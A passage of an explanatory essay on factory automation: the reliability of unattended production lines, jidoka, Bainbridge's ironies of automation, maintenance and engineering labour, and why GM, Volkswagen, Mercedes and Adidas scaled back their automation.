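The formula describes a line in which one fault stops everything, but engineers can avoid building such a line. For instance, they can put a buffer, a small stock of half-finished parts, between stations. If one station stops, those after it keep working from the stock during the repair. With staff present, half an hour's stock easily lasts through a ten-minute repair. If nobody is coming until morning, the later stations stop after half an hour. Buffers therefore help an unattended line mainly with faults that it can clear slowly by itself.

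Duplicate stations help more. Suppose the 100-station line has two machines at every stage, either of which can do all the work, and switching between them never fails. An eight-hour night then succeeds about 99.4 per cent of the time. A 30-day run still almost never succeeds, because each machine has a 51 per cent chance of failing over 720 hours, and both will fail at some of the 100 stages. A spare keeps the line running after the first failure, but someone still has to repair the failed machine before the second one fails.

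Running the machines independently gives the biggest gain. If each of the same 100 machines makes complete parts from its own supply of material, a fault stops only one of them. After a night, fewer than one machine on average is idle, and the shop has made 99.6 per cent of its maximum output. Over 30 days without repairs, about half the machines stop, yet the shop still makes 71 per cent of its maximum. The connected line with no self-recovery would run for an average of 10 of those 720 hours and make 1.4 per cent. This is another reason unattended nights are rarer on assembly lines, where each product needs many operations.

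A shop with 100 separate machines working in parallel can count as running unattended for 30 days even if half of them have stopped by the end. Fanuc's 720-hour figure would be more informative if it came with the share of maximum output.

### When faults are not independent

Multiplying the stations' probabilities is valid only if a fault at one station doesn't change the chance of a fault at another. *Empirical evaluation of exponential and independence assumptions in queueing models* (1999) tests this assumption, and that of a constant failure rate, against data from two car-body welding lines. It describes both as often reasonable, but says that modellers adopt them mainly to keep the mathematics tractable. Vineyard and colleagues, however, found complex interactions between types of failure, especially where human failures were involved, and repairs of one kind that caused failures of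 another. They concluded that common simulation models of flexible manufacturing systems were much too simple.

Shared causes are most dangerous where a plant relies on spares. In August 2023, Toyota suspended production at its Japanese plants after the servers that process parts orders ran out of disk space during maintenance. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so staff could not switch to it. The plants resumed only after staff moved the data to a larger server. Two servers that each fail one day in 1,000 would fail together one day in a million if their failures were independent, but if they share a disk-space problem, they fail together about as often as one fails alone. A power cut or a bad batch of castings can also make machines on a factory floor fail together.

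Clustering can also give the factory more nights without faults. If the 100-station line's faults come in bursts of four, with the same average of 0.8 faults a night, a burst occurs only once every five nights on average, and 82 per cent of nights are free of faults instead of 45. The bad nights are worse, however, and automatic recovery may fail repeatedly because the underlying cause is still there. In *Practice Is Not Free*, failures showed no sign of clustering. The robot placed an object successfully in 8 of 13 attempts straight after a failed placement, compared with 28 of 47 overall. Thirteen attempts are enough to rule out only a large effect.

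Wear makes a machine more likely to fail as its parts age, which contradicts the other assumption, that failure is equally likely at any moment. This can help over a single night, because a fresh tool is much less likely to wear out before morning than one near the end of its life. Over a month, the advantage disappears unless the machine can replace the tool itself, and slower kinds of wear also begin to matter. Vineyard and colleagues cite an estimate that a flexible system runs at 80 per cent utilization or more, compared with 20 per cent for a traditional machine tool, so it wears about four times as much over the same period.

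### Jidoka, or stopping until someone comes

Toyota built its production system on the assumption that machines will have faults and that someone will come to deal with them. The company traces this idea to its founding family's looms. According to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, one device stopped the loom when a warp thread broke, and another stopped it when the weft thread broke or ran out. Nobody had to watch a loom constantly, so one operator could run several, and the cloth had fewer flaws. Toyota calls this principle jidoka, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch".

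A drilling machine can stop itself when a probe detects that a hole is too small, so that it does not ruin the next hundred parts. A display board called an andon lights up to summon a worker, who replaces the drill and checks the parts made since the last good one. The team then looks for the cause. If a new batch of castings was harder than usual, for example, the team might change the supplier's specification or have the machine change drills sooner. Toyota also lets workers pull a cord to stop the line when they notice a defect or fall behind.

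In the formula, jidoka improves detection but does not change the self-recovery share. It may shorten the unattended run, since the machine now stops for faults it would previously have run through. The benefits are less scrap and, once the team has dealt with the cause, a longer time to the next fault. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* adds that workers no longer have to monitor each machine and can spend their time on work that needs skill and judgement.

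During a lights-out night shift, the first two steps, detecting and stopping, still happen, but the other two wait until morning. On a long line, that delay can waste much of the night. Without self-recovery, the 100-station line runs for an average of five and a half hours of an eight-hour night before its first fault, then stands still for the other two and a half. With someone there to clear each fault in ten minutes, the average loss would be about eight minutes. Keeping one person on at night can therefore be the cheapest way to make such a line productive, even though that person would have nothing to repair for most of the shift.

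### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known paper on automation and human skill, is about what happens to a person in that job. Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them, but then leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and nobody chose them because they suit people or belong together.

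Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from using. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Bainbridge argues that a former expert who has only watched for years may perform like the novice, and has to take over when something is already wrong. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use, as does the operator's sense of its present state. That sense takes time to build, so people who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

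Watching for faults is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

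Many experiments support the vigilance limit, but the claim about lost manual skill rests on comparisons between novices and experts, which do not follow any expert through years without practice. The early experiments on computer assistance that Bainbridge reviews had mixed results. In one, people performed worse with the computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, manual control was better for a single simple task, but the autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. In a third, pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, perhaps because it freed them to think.

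Some evidence from factories supports this argument. Vineyard and colleagues note that skilled machinists used to listen and look for worn parts, make small repairs and report problems before they became serious. When flexible systems no longer needed machinists to run the machines, maintenance managers lost that early warning. The plant loses skilled people more than the remaining staff lose skill, but the effect on the plant is similar. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument three decades later and reviewed how well designers had dealt with it in three domains. Their critical review shows that the problem still concerned specialists, but it does not measure how fast anyone's skill declines.

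Bainbridge's warning also applies less to a lathe than to a chemical plant. An operator who takes over a reactor has to stabilize it within minutes, whereas a lathe can stand still while a technician reads the manual. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Machine shops therefore avoid much of the problem of sudden takeover, but they still need someone who can work out why the machine stopped, and that ability also needs practice. The paper recommends a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Toyota partly follows the first remedy by requiring people to master a job by hand before they automate it.

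### Diagnosis and help from a distance

Better diagnosis and remote support are another answer because they let one specialist serve many plants. In the worked example, the 100-station line with 99 per cent self-recovery needs a person about nine times a year. A technician looking after only that line would soon be out of practice, but one covering 30 such lines remotely would deal with about five faults a week. Bainbridge accepts that people who handle frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it.

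Remote specialists need a way to act on what they find. Greenwald's Michigan machine shop still needed someone on site to press start. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) proposes letting a remote operator take control of the robot when it gets into trouble. The robot otherwise tightens bolts automatically, at about 5 seconds each, while a person doing the whole job remotely needs 163 to 240 seconds per bolt. In the autonomous systems that the paper uses for comparison, four of five classes of fault have no recovery path.

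How much labour this saves depends on how long each rescue takes, and the paper gives a range of 12 to 635 seconds for remotely handled faults. Suppose one bolt in 100 needs help. If every rescue takes 12 seconds, the operator is busy about 2 per cent of the time and could in principle look after about 40 robots. At 635 seconds, the operator is busy more than half the time and could not keep up with two. A specialist who switches between dozens of plants also has to catch up on what each plant was doing before the fault. This only delays the restart of a stopped bolting robot, but in a process that nobody can safely stop, the specialist may not have time to catch up.

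## Who maintains and redesigns an automated plant?

Even a factory that never had an unexpected fault would need people, because cutters wear down, machines need servicing, gauges drift, and customers eventually want a different product. Firms can schedule this work for the daytime, so a factory that is empty at midnight may have many people working in it in the morning.

### Before the machines start

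The Italian gunmaker Beretta is a good example of this planned work. Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School described its factory in a 1988 paper that appears in Ranta's (1989) *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing*. In 1987 Beretta began piloting a flexible manufacturing system for receivers, a major part of a gun. The new line had 24 machining centres in cells of three, compared with 41 machines on the old line. One worker managed each cell, which could make 45 different parts.

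In such a system, someone clamps each raw part to a pallet and enters its number, and the computer then directs the transport and the cutting. Before cutting starts, a worker or a measuring machine "qualifies" the part by checking that it is the part recorded in the computer, that earlier operations are complete and that it sits in exactly the right place. The tools need a similar check for length, diameter and wear, and the program then shifts its cutting path to compensate for small errors.

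Software can take over much of this calibration. At Fabco-Air, the Florida firm that runs lathes all weekend, cameras now measure finished parts and the controller adjusts for tool wear with nobody there, according to Machine Design. But someone first has to work out how much each machine varies when nothing is wrong, so that the software can distinguish tool wear from normal variation. Beretta gave that job to a new programming section, which grew to 22 people and became the largest group in its quality department.

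Preventive maintenance means servicing or replacing a part before it is likely to fail. The timing is stricter when machines run unattended. A drill with six hours of life left is still useful on a day shift, but someone has to replace it or load a spare before a 12-hour unattended night run.

An automated line can switch between products it is already set up to make with almost no labour, but adding a new product takes much longer. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* describes a watch factory with 150 robots that could make 3,000 different watches and switch between models in about 15 seconds. The plant's 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new products, at a rate of three a day. If they did nothing else, each new watch took about 13 days of an engineer's work. In machining, most of the effort of adding a product goes into the program,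 and Beretta's program for one gun barrel had 6,300 lines.

### Jaikumar's survey of Japan and the United States

Jaikumar's best-known article, "Postindustrial Manufacturing" (1986), is about how differently firms used this ability to add products. It compares 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The machines and the work were similar, but the averages that The Christian Science Monitor reported were far apart:

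| Average | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts made on one system | 10 | 93 |
| New products introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Utilization | 52% | 84% |

The last row is surprising because engineers have to test each new product's program on the machine, which should reduce running time. Yet the Japanese systems introduced 22 times as many new products and still ran for more of the time. One explanation is that engineers who stay with a system after its installation also make it more reliable.

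Jaikumar blamed American managers. A heavy-equipment maker in the Midwest made eight different parts a year on its system and discouraged workers from changing anything. The system raised productivity, but the firm was using it like a mass-production line. The firm presumably needed fewer engineers than Seiko did. How much redesign is left for people therefore depends partly on how often a firm wants to change its product, and making the same thing for longer removes much of this work.

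A larger data set casts doubt on part of the contrast. Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, analysed 799 flexible systems, including 167 in Japan and 137 in the United States. The average number of product variants was between 172 and 182 in each of the five countries with the most systems. Japanese systems did make smaller batches, averaging 104 pieces against 128 in America, but the gap is modest. The two studies may have counted variants differently, and many firms in the database did not report every figure. Tchijov's result weakens the claim that American systems made only a few parts. It is much less useful for judging how often firms added new products, because a system can make the same 170 parts for ten years.

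Jaikumar also thought that unattended running would make the engineers' work more important. Beretta hoped to load 35 blank receivers at the start of a shift and have them all finished by the end, with no operator present. It had not managed this by 1988, though Japanese machine-tool firms had shown that it was possible. To run the system unattended, engineers would have to foresee every contingency and write a response to it before the system made its first part. Nearly all the costs managers can control would then come before production, and work on the product would consist of creating new parts and processes.

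In Jaikumar's view, an operator who writes a perfect program has cloned themselves and is left with no job or a very dull one. Jaikumar concluded that managers have to keep introducing new products, or the firm will lose the skilled people it needs to innovate. On this argument, some continuing redesign helps the firm keep its skilled workers, apart from any customer demand for new guns.

### How the mix of jobs changed

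Beretta also has an unusually long record of who worked there as it automated. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) gives Jaikumar's figures for the smallest efficient plant under each method of production. Line workers make the parts, and staff are the engineers, planners, inspectors and others who support them.

| Method, and year Beretta introduced it | Line workers | Staff | Machines |
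|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific management, 1928 | 240 | 60 | 150 |
| Statistical process control, 1950 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Numerical control, 1976 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing, 1987 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The staff's share of the workforce rose at every step, from a fifth to two-thirds, but only the first step added staff jobs. In 1950 Beretta began to chart its measurements to catch processes drifting out of control, which added 40 staff jobs and cut 40 line jobs. The two later steps cut both groups. Between 1950 and 1987 the number of staff fell by 80 per cent and that of line workers by 95 per cent. Automation therefore removed much of the indirect labour too, though more slowly than line labour, much as it did in the American oil refineries.

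The table covers only one gunmaker, Beretta, and its 1987 row describes a method the company was only starting to try. Crews can also shrink without the firm losing jobs. After Beretta introduced numerical control, it tripled in size in eight years with no net change in its workforce. Tchijov's averages also show crews shrinking, but they don't confirm the mix of workers. Flexible systems cut the personnel needed by a factor of 6 in Japan and 4.7 in the United States, but by only about 2.5 in Britain and West Germany.

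The jobs also changed. On Beretta's numerically controlled barrel line, 12 operators were responsible for 168 operations, or 14 each, compared with about three each on an older type of line. Each operator inspected the parts and could change the procedures, which had been staff work. A much smaller and more recent example is Athena 3D, an Arizona 3D-printing firm where technicians used to change the beds of up to 16 printers by hand. A robot now does this, and Machine Design reports that the technicians moved to quality control, maintenance and process management. Its account comes from a case study by Fanuc, the robot's maker.

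Bohn explains why a machine builder can rarely do all the thinking once and sell it with the machine. At the highest speeds and precision, individual machines have quirks, and every plant, line and part adds more, so most problems are new and specific to one place. For years, for example, programmers could not make a machine detect chatter, a vibration that spoils the surface and that any machinist can hear, so they ran the machine more slowly. Someone who understood when a particular part would chatter could speed the machine up again.

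Improving a process also takes more than a good theory. Bohn cites a study of 62 improvement projects in wire-making, in which the only projects that improved performance did a lot of work both developing a theory of the cause and testing changes on the factory floor. Many of the 62 projects made performance worse.

### Chip plants

Modern chip plants automate more of their routine decisions than most factories do. The newer plants generally build chips on silicon wafers 300 mm across. Robots load the wafers into the machines, and an automatic transport system carries them between processes. Golra, who works for a firm that sells automation software, says in *Why Automation, Not Wafer Size, Determines Semiconductor Fab Cycle Time* that wafer size matters less than it used to because new 200 mm plants increasingly use the same equipment.

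*Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by someone who works in a less advanced chip plant, follows a batch of 25 wafers through production. Before sending the batch to a furnace, software checks that the furnace is free, its recent test wafers were good and its settings match the approved list. The software also picks the recipe and uses measurements from one step to adjust the next. If a thickness reading looks wrong, a good system repeats the measurement automatically, which takes about two hours, whereas in an older plant the batch waits four hours for a person to do it.

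People still decide what to change. An engineer who wants to alter a process proposes the change and gets approval to try it on a few wafers. The software can split a batch into groups, treat each group differently and recombine them, but the engineer chooses the conditions. If the electrical tests look good, the engineer asks for approval to apply the change to every wafer.

Technicians do the repairs and much of the servicing. A sample maintenance note in the essay describes a lift that kept sticking. The technician removed several parts to find the cause, replaced all three of the suspect type because the machine was already open, and recorded the new serial numbers. The next person to work on the machine needs that record because no sensor would show that the technician had also replaced two good parts.

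Someone also has to decide which spare parts to keep, and how many. Suppose a dozen machines together break one part a month on average, and a replacement takes a month to arrive. If the failures are random, one spare will not be enough in 26 per cent of months, and two will not be enough in 8 per cent. The essay recommends a second spare because a stopped machine often costs more than the part. Its author has never heard of a plant where software forecasts failures this way and orders the parts, but thinks good enough programmers could automate almost anything in a chip plant.

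That would move more of the work to the programmers, and the technicians' job has already shifted somewhat toward programming. MATEC, a technical training centre in Arizona, worked with chip companies to publish skill standards for technicians in highly automated plants. The standards cover operating systems, programming, control networks and automated transport. The essay describes the kinds of work that remain but gives no headcounts.

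### The Proprinter, and two sources of gain

Redesign can also save labour without any automation. IBM's Proprinter, a cheap dot-matrix printer from the 1980s, had as few parts as possible and no screws, springs, pulleys or belts. According to Home Computer Museum's *IBM Proprinter 4201*, this made it possible to build the printer on an automated line. As engineers tell the story, once IBM had simplified the printer for robots, people could assemble it by hand so easily that robots would have saved little more labour.

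Products that a robot can assemble are usually easy for a person to assemble too, but many that are easy for a person are impossible for a robot. A person can hold a part in one hand and a tool in the other. The usual assembly robot has one hand and moves along only three or four axes, according to Assembly Magazine's *Design for Robotic Assembly* (2005), so designers have to let it build the product up in layers.

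Westinghouse thought the Proprinter such a good example of design for quick assembly that it made a training film about the printer for its own engineers. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* describes the film. One Hackaday reader, a former repair technician, remembers the Proprinter being as easy to repair as the film suggests. Another dislikes plastic clips in general because they often break when someone opens the case, so designing for quick assembly can make maintenance harder.

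A firm could easily credit robots with labour savings that came from redesigning the product. Suppose a printer takes 30 minutes to assemble by hand. Engineers simplify the design so that workers can assemble it by hand in five minutes, and robots then take over the work. The redesign saved 25 of the 30 minutes. The robots saved the other five, and the firm still has to pay for them and the people who look after them.

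A fair test of an automated line therefore compares it with people assembling the same redesigned product. Few firms have a reason to run that test once they have bought the robots. Fanuc's redesigned motor controller, for example, took far less time to assemble than the earlier version, but it was also much simpler, and the published times do not show how long a person would have needed to build it. Even when robots save little themselves, they may contribute indirectly, because the plan to use them may have led the engineers to simplify the product.

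### Why the last workers stay

The people who remain in an automated plant often cost little compared with the income they protect. Suppose a production line earns $20,000 an hour after materials and energy, and nothing when it stops. Four technicians at $60 an hour cost $240 an hour in total. They pay for themselves if they keep the line running for an extra 1.2 per cent of the time, or just under six minutes in an eight-hour shift.

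Removing all four around the clock would save about $2.1 million a year on a line that earns about $175 million. Even a free system would save nothing if it replaced them but left the line running 1.2 per cent less. This helps explain why IBM's managers gave up on removing "the last person" from their assembly lines.

Employing one technician at night is an even better bargain. On the 100-station line in the previous section, a technician who clears faults saves about two hours and 20 minutes of production a night. At $20,000 an hour, that is worth about $47,000, and the technician costs $480.

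A small machine shop, by contrast, would lose money by paying a technician to watch its machines overnight. If a lathe earns $40 an hour, the technician would cost more than it could make. With ten lathes, the technician would have to save 15 per cent of the shop's output to be worth the wage, and independent lathes in good order don't stop that often. Kevin Cradduck, who runs operations at Fabco-Air, reasons similarly that it isn't worth driving in for a stopped machine that had only two hours of work left.

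Running unattended at night makes most sense where an hour of machine time is cheap and the machines don't depend on each other. An expensive, tightly linked plant may have the best reason to keep a few people on the floor, even if it has far more automation per worker. This assumes that the plant can sell everything it makes, since a plant with spare capacity can make up lost hours later. Some firms would remove the last workers anyway because the work is dangerous or because they cannot find technicians to hire.

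### Predictive maintenance and AI in 2026

Predictive maintenance replaces a part when data from the machine suggest the part is about to fail, instead of on a fixed schedule. If the forecasts are good, a plant throws away fewer working parts and has fewer unexpected breakdowns at night. Better information has already changed the job at Fabco-Air. Around 2008, a machine that stopped at night phoned an employee, who came in to restart it. By 2023, operators could check a dashboard on their phones first, and the company was linking its machines to software that alerts the maintenance crew. Cradduck hoped the crew would eventually arrive already knowing what was wrong.

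Most plants have not got much further. Singh reported in September 2026 that maintenance specialists still described mainly pilot programmes and narrow uses such as spotting unusual readings. Many firms have what they call a digital twin, a computer model that runs on live data from the equipment. Often the model can display what it finds but cannot act on the machine, so somebody has to be awake at night to read it. Singh thinks that letting models act on machines will require common data standards and managers who trust a model to order a tool change unsupervised.

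Technicians still have to make repairs, even when a model predicts failures perfectly. If it predicts on Tuesday that a bearing will fail on Friday, a technician can replace the bearing on Wednesday or Thursday, and the plant avoids losing a night's production. Prediction mostly moves maintenance from the night to the day, which allows longer unattended runs.

AI agents could make a bigger difference to the engineers. Zhang (2026) argues in *Agent Manufacturing* that earlier waves of automation left coordination to people, such as turning a customer's request into something the plant can make, rescheduling after a disturbance and finding the cause of a fault. Agents based on large AI models are the first technology suited to this work. They have got furthest with design, where an agent can suggest a shape for a new part and warn that a wall is likely to sink as the plastic cools. If agents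 could also write and test the program, adding a product might take far less of an engineer's time than Seiko's 13 days, and firms might then add many more products.

Factories had barely begun to use agents this way by the spring of 2026. Zhang cites a survey of agents in industrial automation in which three-quarters of the systems were between a laboratory test and a realistic demonstration, and only 9.1 per cent had evidence related to actual deployment. These figures measure adoption, and the models have improved quickly since, so the figures are a poor guide to what an agent could do in a factory today. Zhang would have managers keep setting the objectives and auditing the results however good the agents become, because someone has to be accountable for them.

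## Why did GM, Volkswagen and Adidas pull back from automation?

The robots that General Motors and Volkswagen installed in the 1980s went wrong too often to deliver the savings the companies expected. Adidas pulled back because its two automated shoe factories could make only a few kinds of shoe and were far from most of its suppliers. None of the three gave up automation altogether. Car makers in general kept their welding robots and bought more, but they retreated mainly from final assembly, where workers fit trim, wiring, seats and other parts to the painted body. Some of the automation there was over-automation, meaning that it made total output, cost or quality worse than when people did the same step.

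### GM's spending and the Hamtramck plant

Roger Smith, who chaired GM in the 1980s, expected technology to put the company ahead of its Japanese rivals. Estimates of what GM spent on it vary widely. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives that total for a ten-year period. A project on the University of Texas website gives $42 billion between 1980 and 1987 for re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, from November 1986, puts GM's capital spending at up to $10 billion or $11 billion a year, much of it on advanced assembly methods. Ten years at slightly below that rate would total about $90 billion, so the Lean Blog figure is probably GM's entire capital spending. Even the $42 billion must include plenty of ordinary buildings and machinery.

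GM's showcase was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carts), according to the University of Texas's *GM's Plants*. Robots sprayed paint and fitted parts, while computers matched parts to cars.

The best-known story about Hamtramck is that its robots painted each other. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) attributes it to the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller. Her book *Rude Awakening* also describes lines that stood still for hours while technicians debugged software, and computers whose faulty instructions put body parts on the wrong cars. University of Texas' *Results*, which draws on a 1991 article in The Economist, adds that robots smashed cars and monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read. These anecdotes don't show how often the robots painted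 each other or how much production the plant lost.

Larry Tibbitts, the plant's manager, gave better evidence when he recalled that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved production and efficiency. He may have exaggerated how bad the plant was before he turned it around, but he was also admitting that his employer had wasted money. GM's wider retreat is well documented too. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that by late 1986 the company was delaying, shrinking or cancelling several high-technology projects.

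### NUMMI

Meanwhile, GM co-owned a plant that did well with less automation: New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California. GM had closed its factory there in 1982. Toyota's managers reopened it in 1984 with a workforce made up of 80 per cent former GM Fremont employees. They replaced a long list of narrow job categories with two, organized people into small teams and, according to the University of Texas's *Failure Reasons*, gave workers more power to stop the line when they saw a problem.

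*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared NUMMI with a conventional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. After adjustments for differences in the cars and the work each plant did, NUMMI needed 19 hours of labour per car and Framingham needed 31. Buyers reported 45 assembly defects per 100 cars from NUMMI and 135 from Framingham. The comparison somewhat exaggerates NUMMI's advantage, because Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in a later survey by the same researchers.

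The University of Texas reports that NUMMI was as productive as GM's high-tech factories, but NUMMI made small cars designed by Toyota, and a factory looks more productive when its cars are easy to build. GM saw the effect of design when it compared its new plant at Fairfax, Kansas, with a Ford plant near Atlanta that made cars of similar size and price. Its engineers took both cars apart and reconstructed how each plant built them. Womack and colleagues report that GM attributed 41 per cent of Ford's lead in productivity to a design that was easier to assemble. Ford's front bumper, for example, had 10 parts, compared with 100 in GM's. GM attributed another 48 per cent to the way Ford ran its factory. The GM plant was more automated than Ford's, but its automation did not narrow the gap.

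### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen went further than GM in automating final assembly, the hardest stage to automate. In 1983 it opened Hall 54 at Wolfsburg, where machines did 25 per cent of the assembly work. Hessler (2014) explains that car makers had hardly automated this stage before, although it was among the most expensive and labour-intensive parts of production. Ten years later, the share in most other plants was still only 1 or 2 per cent, though companies measure it in different ways.

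Volkswagen changed the Golf to suit the machines. Engineers left the front of the body open during assembly so that a machine could push the engine straight in. They also chose screws with cone-shaped tips, which slide into a hole even if they are slightly off centre. According to a December 1988 article in the Zwischengas archive, a computer matched each car body to a customer's order, then called up the right engine and gearbox from a store and had them placed on an auxiliary frame developed for automatic assembly. The article credits the system with better quality, more flexibility and far less overhead work, which is hard on people's arms and backs.

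The robots were at first a source of pride, but they soon proved error-prone. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, MacDuffie and Pil (1996) describe visiting car plants around the world and seeing automated equipment with failure rates as high as 30 per cent. Some plants worked overtime or even added a third shift to make up for the downtime. MacDuffie and Pil do not give a failure rate for Hall 54, but they name Volkswagen, Fiat and GM among the companies whose campaigns to automate assembly had disappointing results despite massive investment.

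Decades later, automation in Volkswagen's assembly work was still well below the 25 per cent in Hall 54. Sebastian Schmickartz, who was in charge of production at a planned plant near Wolfsburg, told Assembly magazine that assembly was "still 90 percent manual work". Volkswagen planned to automate 20 to 30 per cent of it at the new plant, mainly by replacing about 50 parts at a time with a single casting, but dropped the plan for a separate plant in 2023.

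### The MIT car-plant study

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared enough plants to test what these individual cases suggest. John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, started with four plants in 1986 and had surveyed 38 by his 1988 master's thesis. John Paul MacDuffie helped expand the survey to 70 plants in 1989 and 1990, and a second round in 1993 and 1994 covered 88.

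Their main measure was hours of labour per car. MacDuffie and Pil (1995) explain in *The International Assembly Plant Study* that it covers indirect and salaried staff as well as direct workers, so a plant could not improve its score by replacing assemblers with technicians. The researchers counted only tasks that nearly every plant performs, and adjusted for absenteeism, the size of the car and its optional equipment. They measured quality by the defects that American buyers reported, excluding any that an assembly plant could not have caused. They had no good measure of how easy each car was to put together in final assembly, a serious gap given what GM found at Fairfax.

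Krafcik's early results favoured management over automation as a predictor of plant performance. His 1988 article "Triumph of the Lean Production System" found that an index of teamwork, workers' range of skills, absenteeism and the space set aside for repairs predicted productivity far better than a plant's level of automation did, according to Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013). Krafcik and Roos (1988), in *High Performance Manufacturing*, also found management policy to be the best predictor of performance in a sample of 54 plants.

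In larger samples of plants, automation looked more important. Womack and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about a third of the differences in productivity. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, analysed 62 mass-market plants and found a correlation of −0.67 between the share of automated steps and hours per car, which is equivalent to 45 per cent of the variation in hours. Their index of how a plant organized its work had a correlation of −0.59 with hours per car, or about 35 per cent of the variation. The two percentages overlap because well-organized plants also tended to have more robots.

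The same authors split the plants by automation and by organization. "Lean" plants keep small stocks, work in teams and expect workers to solve problems, while "mass production" plants rely on large stocks and specialized jobs. The averages were:

| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

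Within each column, the more automated plants needed 11 to 13 fewer hours per car. Within each row, lean plants needed six to eight fewer hours than mass-production plants. Automation was associated with bigger labour savings than organization was, even in mass-production plants, although very few plants were lean with little automation. But while moving from low to moderate automation was associated with better results in all types of plant, moving from moderate to high was associated with better results only in lean plants.

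This makes it harder to interpret one of the most quoted findings of the study by Womack and colleagues, that badly organized high-tech plants add about as many indirect technical and service workers as they remove direct ones. That cannot be true of mass-production plants in general, because the more automated ones averaged 11 fewer hours even with technicians' hours included, so the finding must describe the worst cases. One was the most automated European plant, where machines did 48 per cent of the steps. It needed 70 per cent more labour per car than the world's most efficient plant, a Japanese one that had automated only 34 per cent.

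The results also differ sharply within each factory. MacDuffie and Pil found that automation clearly reduced labour in the body shop, where robots weld, and in the paint shop, but not in final assembly, because the machines there needed so much maintenance. Final assembly employed 60 per cent of production workers, yet the average plant had automated only six of its steps, most often sealing and fitting the windscreen. Many plants were instead buying what MacDuffie and Pil call "automation assist", such as arms that hold a heavy seat in place while a worker bolts it down. This equipment was cheap and seemed to improve performance considerably.

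### Mercedes, Adidas and the cost of variety

In February 2016 Mercedes-Benz said it was replacing some robots with people at its Sindelfingen plant in Germany. "We're saving money and safeguarding our future by employing more people," said Markus Schäfer, the company's head of production (Fortune, 2016). He told Bloomberg that robots could not deal with the number of variants. Buyers of the S-Class saloon could choose among heated or cooled cup holders, carbon-fibre trim and four kinds of cap for the tyre valves, according to Business Standard's *Mercedes boots robots from the production line* (2016). Ten such features with four options each would allow more than a million different cars.

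Schäfer's most specific complaint, reported in a Guardian article quoted in the forum post *Mercedes to replace Robots by Humans*, was that robots took weeks to reprogram and realign, while skilled people could change a production line in a weekend. A line that has to stand still for three weeks once every seven years loses less than 1 per cent of its production, but one that has to do so twice a year loses 12 per cent. Mercedes still kept many robots. International Business Times' *Mercedes-Benz replaces robots with more capable humans* reports that it was moving to smaller, lighter machines that workers would use themselves.

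Adidas hoped automation would make it cheaper to produce a variety of shoes. It opened Speedfactories in Ansbach, Germany, in 2016 and near Atlanta soon afterwards to make new designs close to its customers instead of shipping them from Asia. Each was meant to produce about 500,000 pairs a year with around 160 staff, or roughly 12 pairs per person per working day, so neither was close to lights-out. Together they would have made about 0.25 per cent of the more than 400 million pairs Adidas sold each year.

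The machines mostly made running shoes with knitted uppers. They could not make leather shoes with rubber soles, such as the popular Stan Smith, because their parts are joined differently. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both factories by April 2020 and that two of its Asian suppliers would use the technology. It said production made more sense where the know-how and other suppliers already were. The decision was evidence against small automated factories in rich countries, though Adidas still saw a use for the technology.

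### Was it the technology, the managers, the variety or automation itself?

Immature technology explains a good deal of the pullback. The robots of the 1980s were unreliable and their software was new. Experience did help. MacDuffie and Pil found no link between automation and quality in 1989, but by 1993–94 the more automated plants had fewer defects. They think companies had learned to use the equipment better and had removed what did not work. But immature technology cannot explain why plants with similar machines performed so differently in the same year.

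That difference is the best argument for blaming managers. A case study from the Tuck School of Business notes that GM abolished two manufacturing divisions and reorganized production while it was automating, so plants had to handle both changes at once. Womack and colleagues found low morale and little real teamwork in GM's showcase plants, where workers doubted that managers knew what they were doing. Ford's workers, by contrast, cooperated well under a much older contract. Later data also support the argument. *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, by MacDuffie and Pil, reports that American-owned plants in both rounds of the survey cut their hours per car by 17 per cent between 1989 and 1993–94. Their average level of automation rose only from 34 to 35 per cent over roughly the same period. Jaikumar had reached a similar conclusion about American managers in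 his survey of machining systems.

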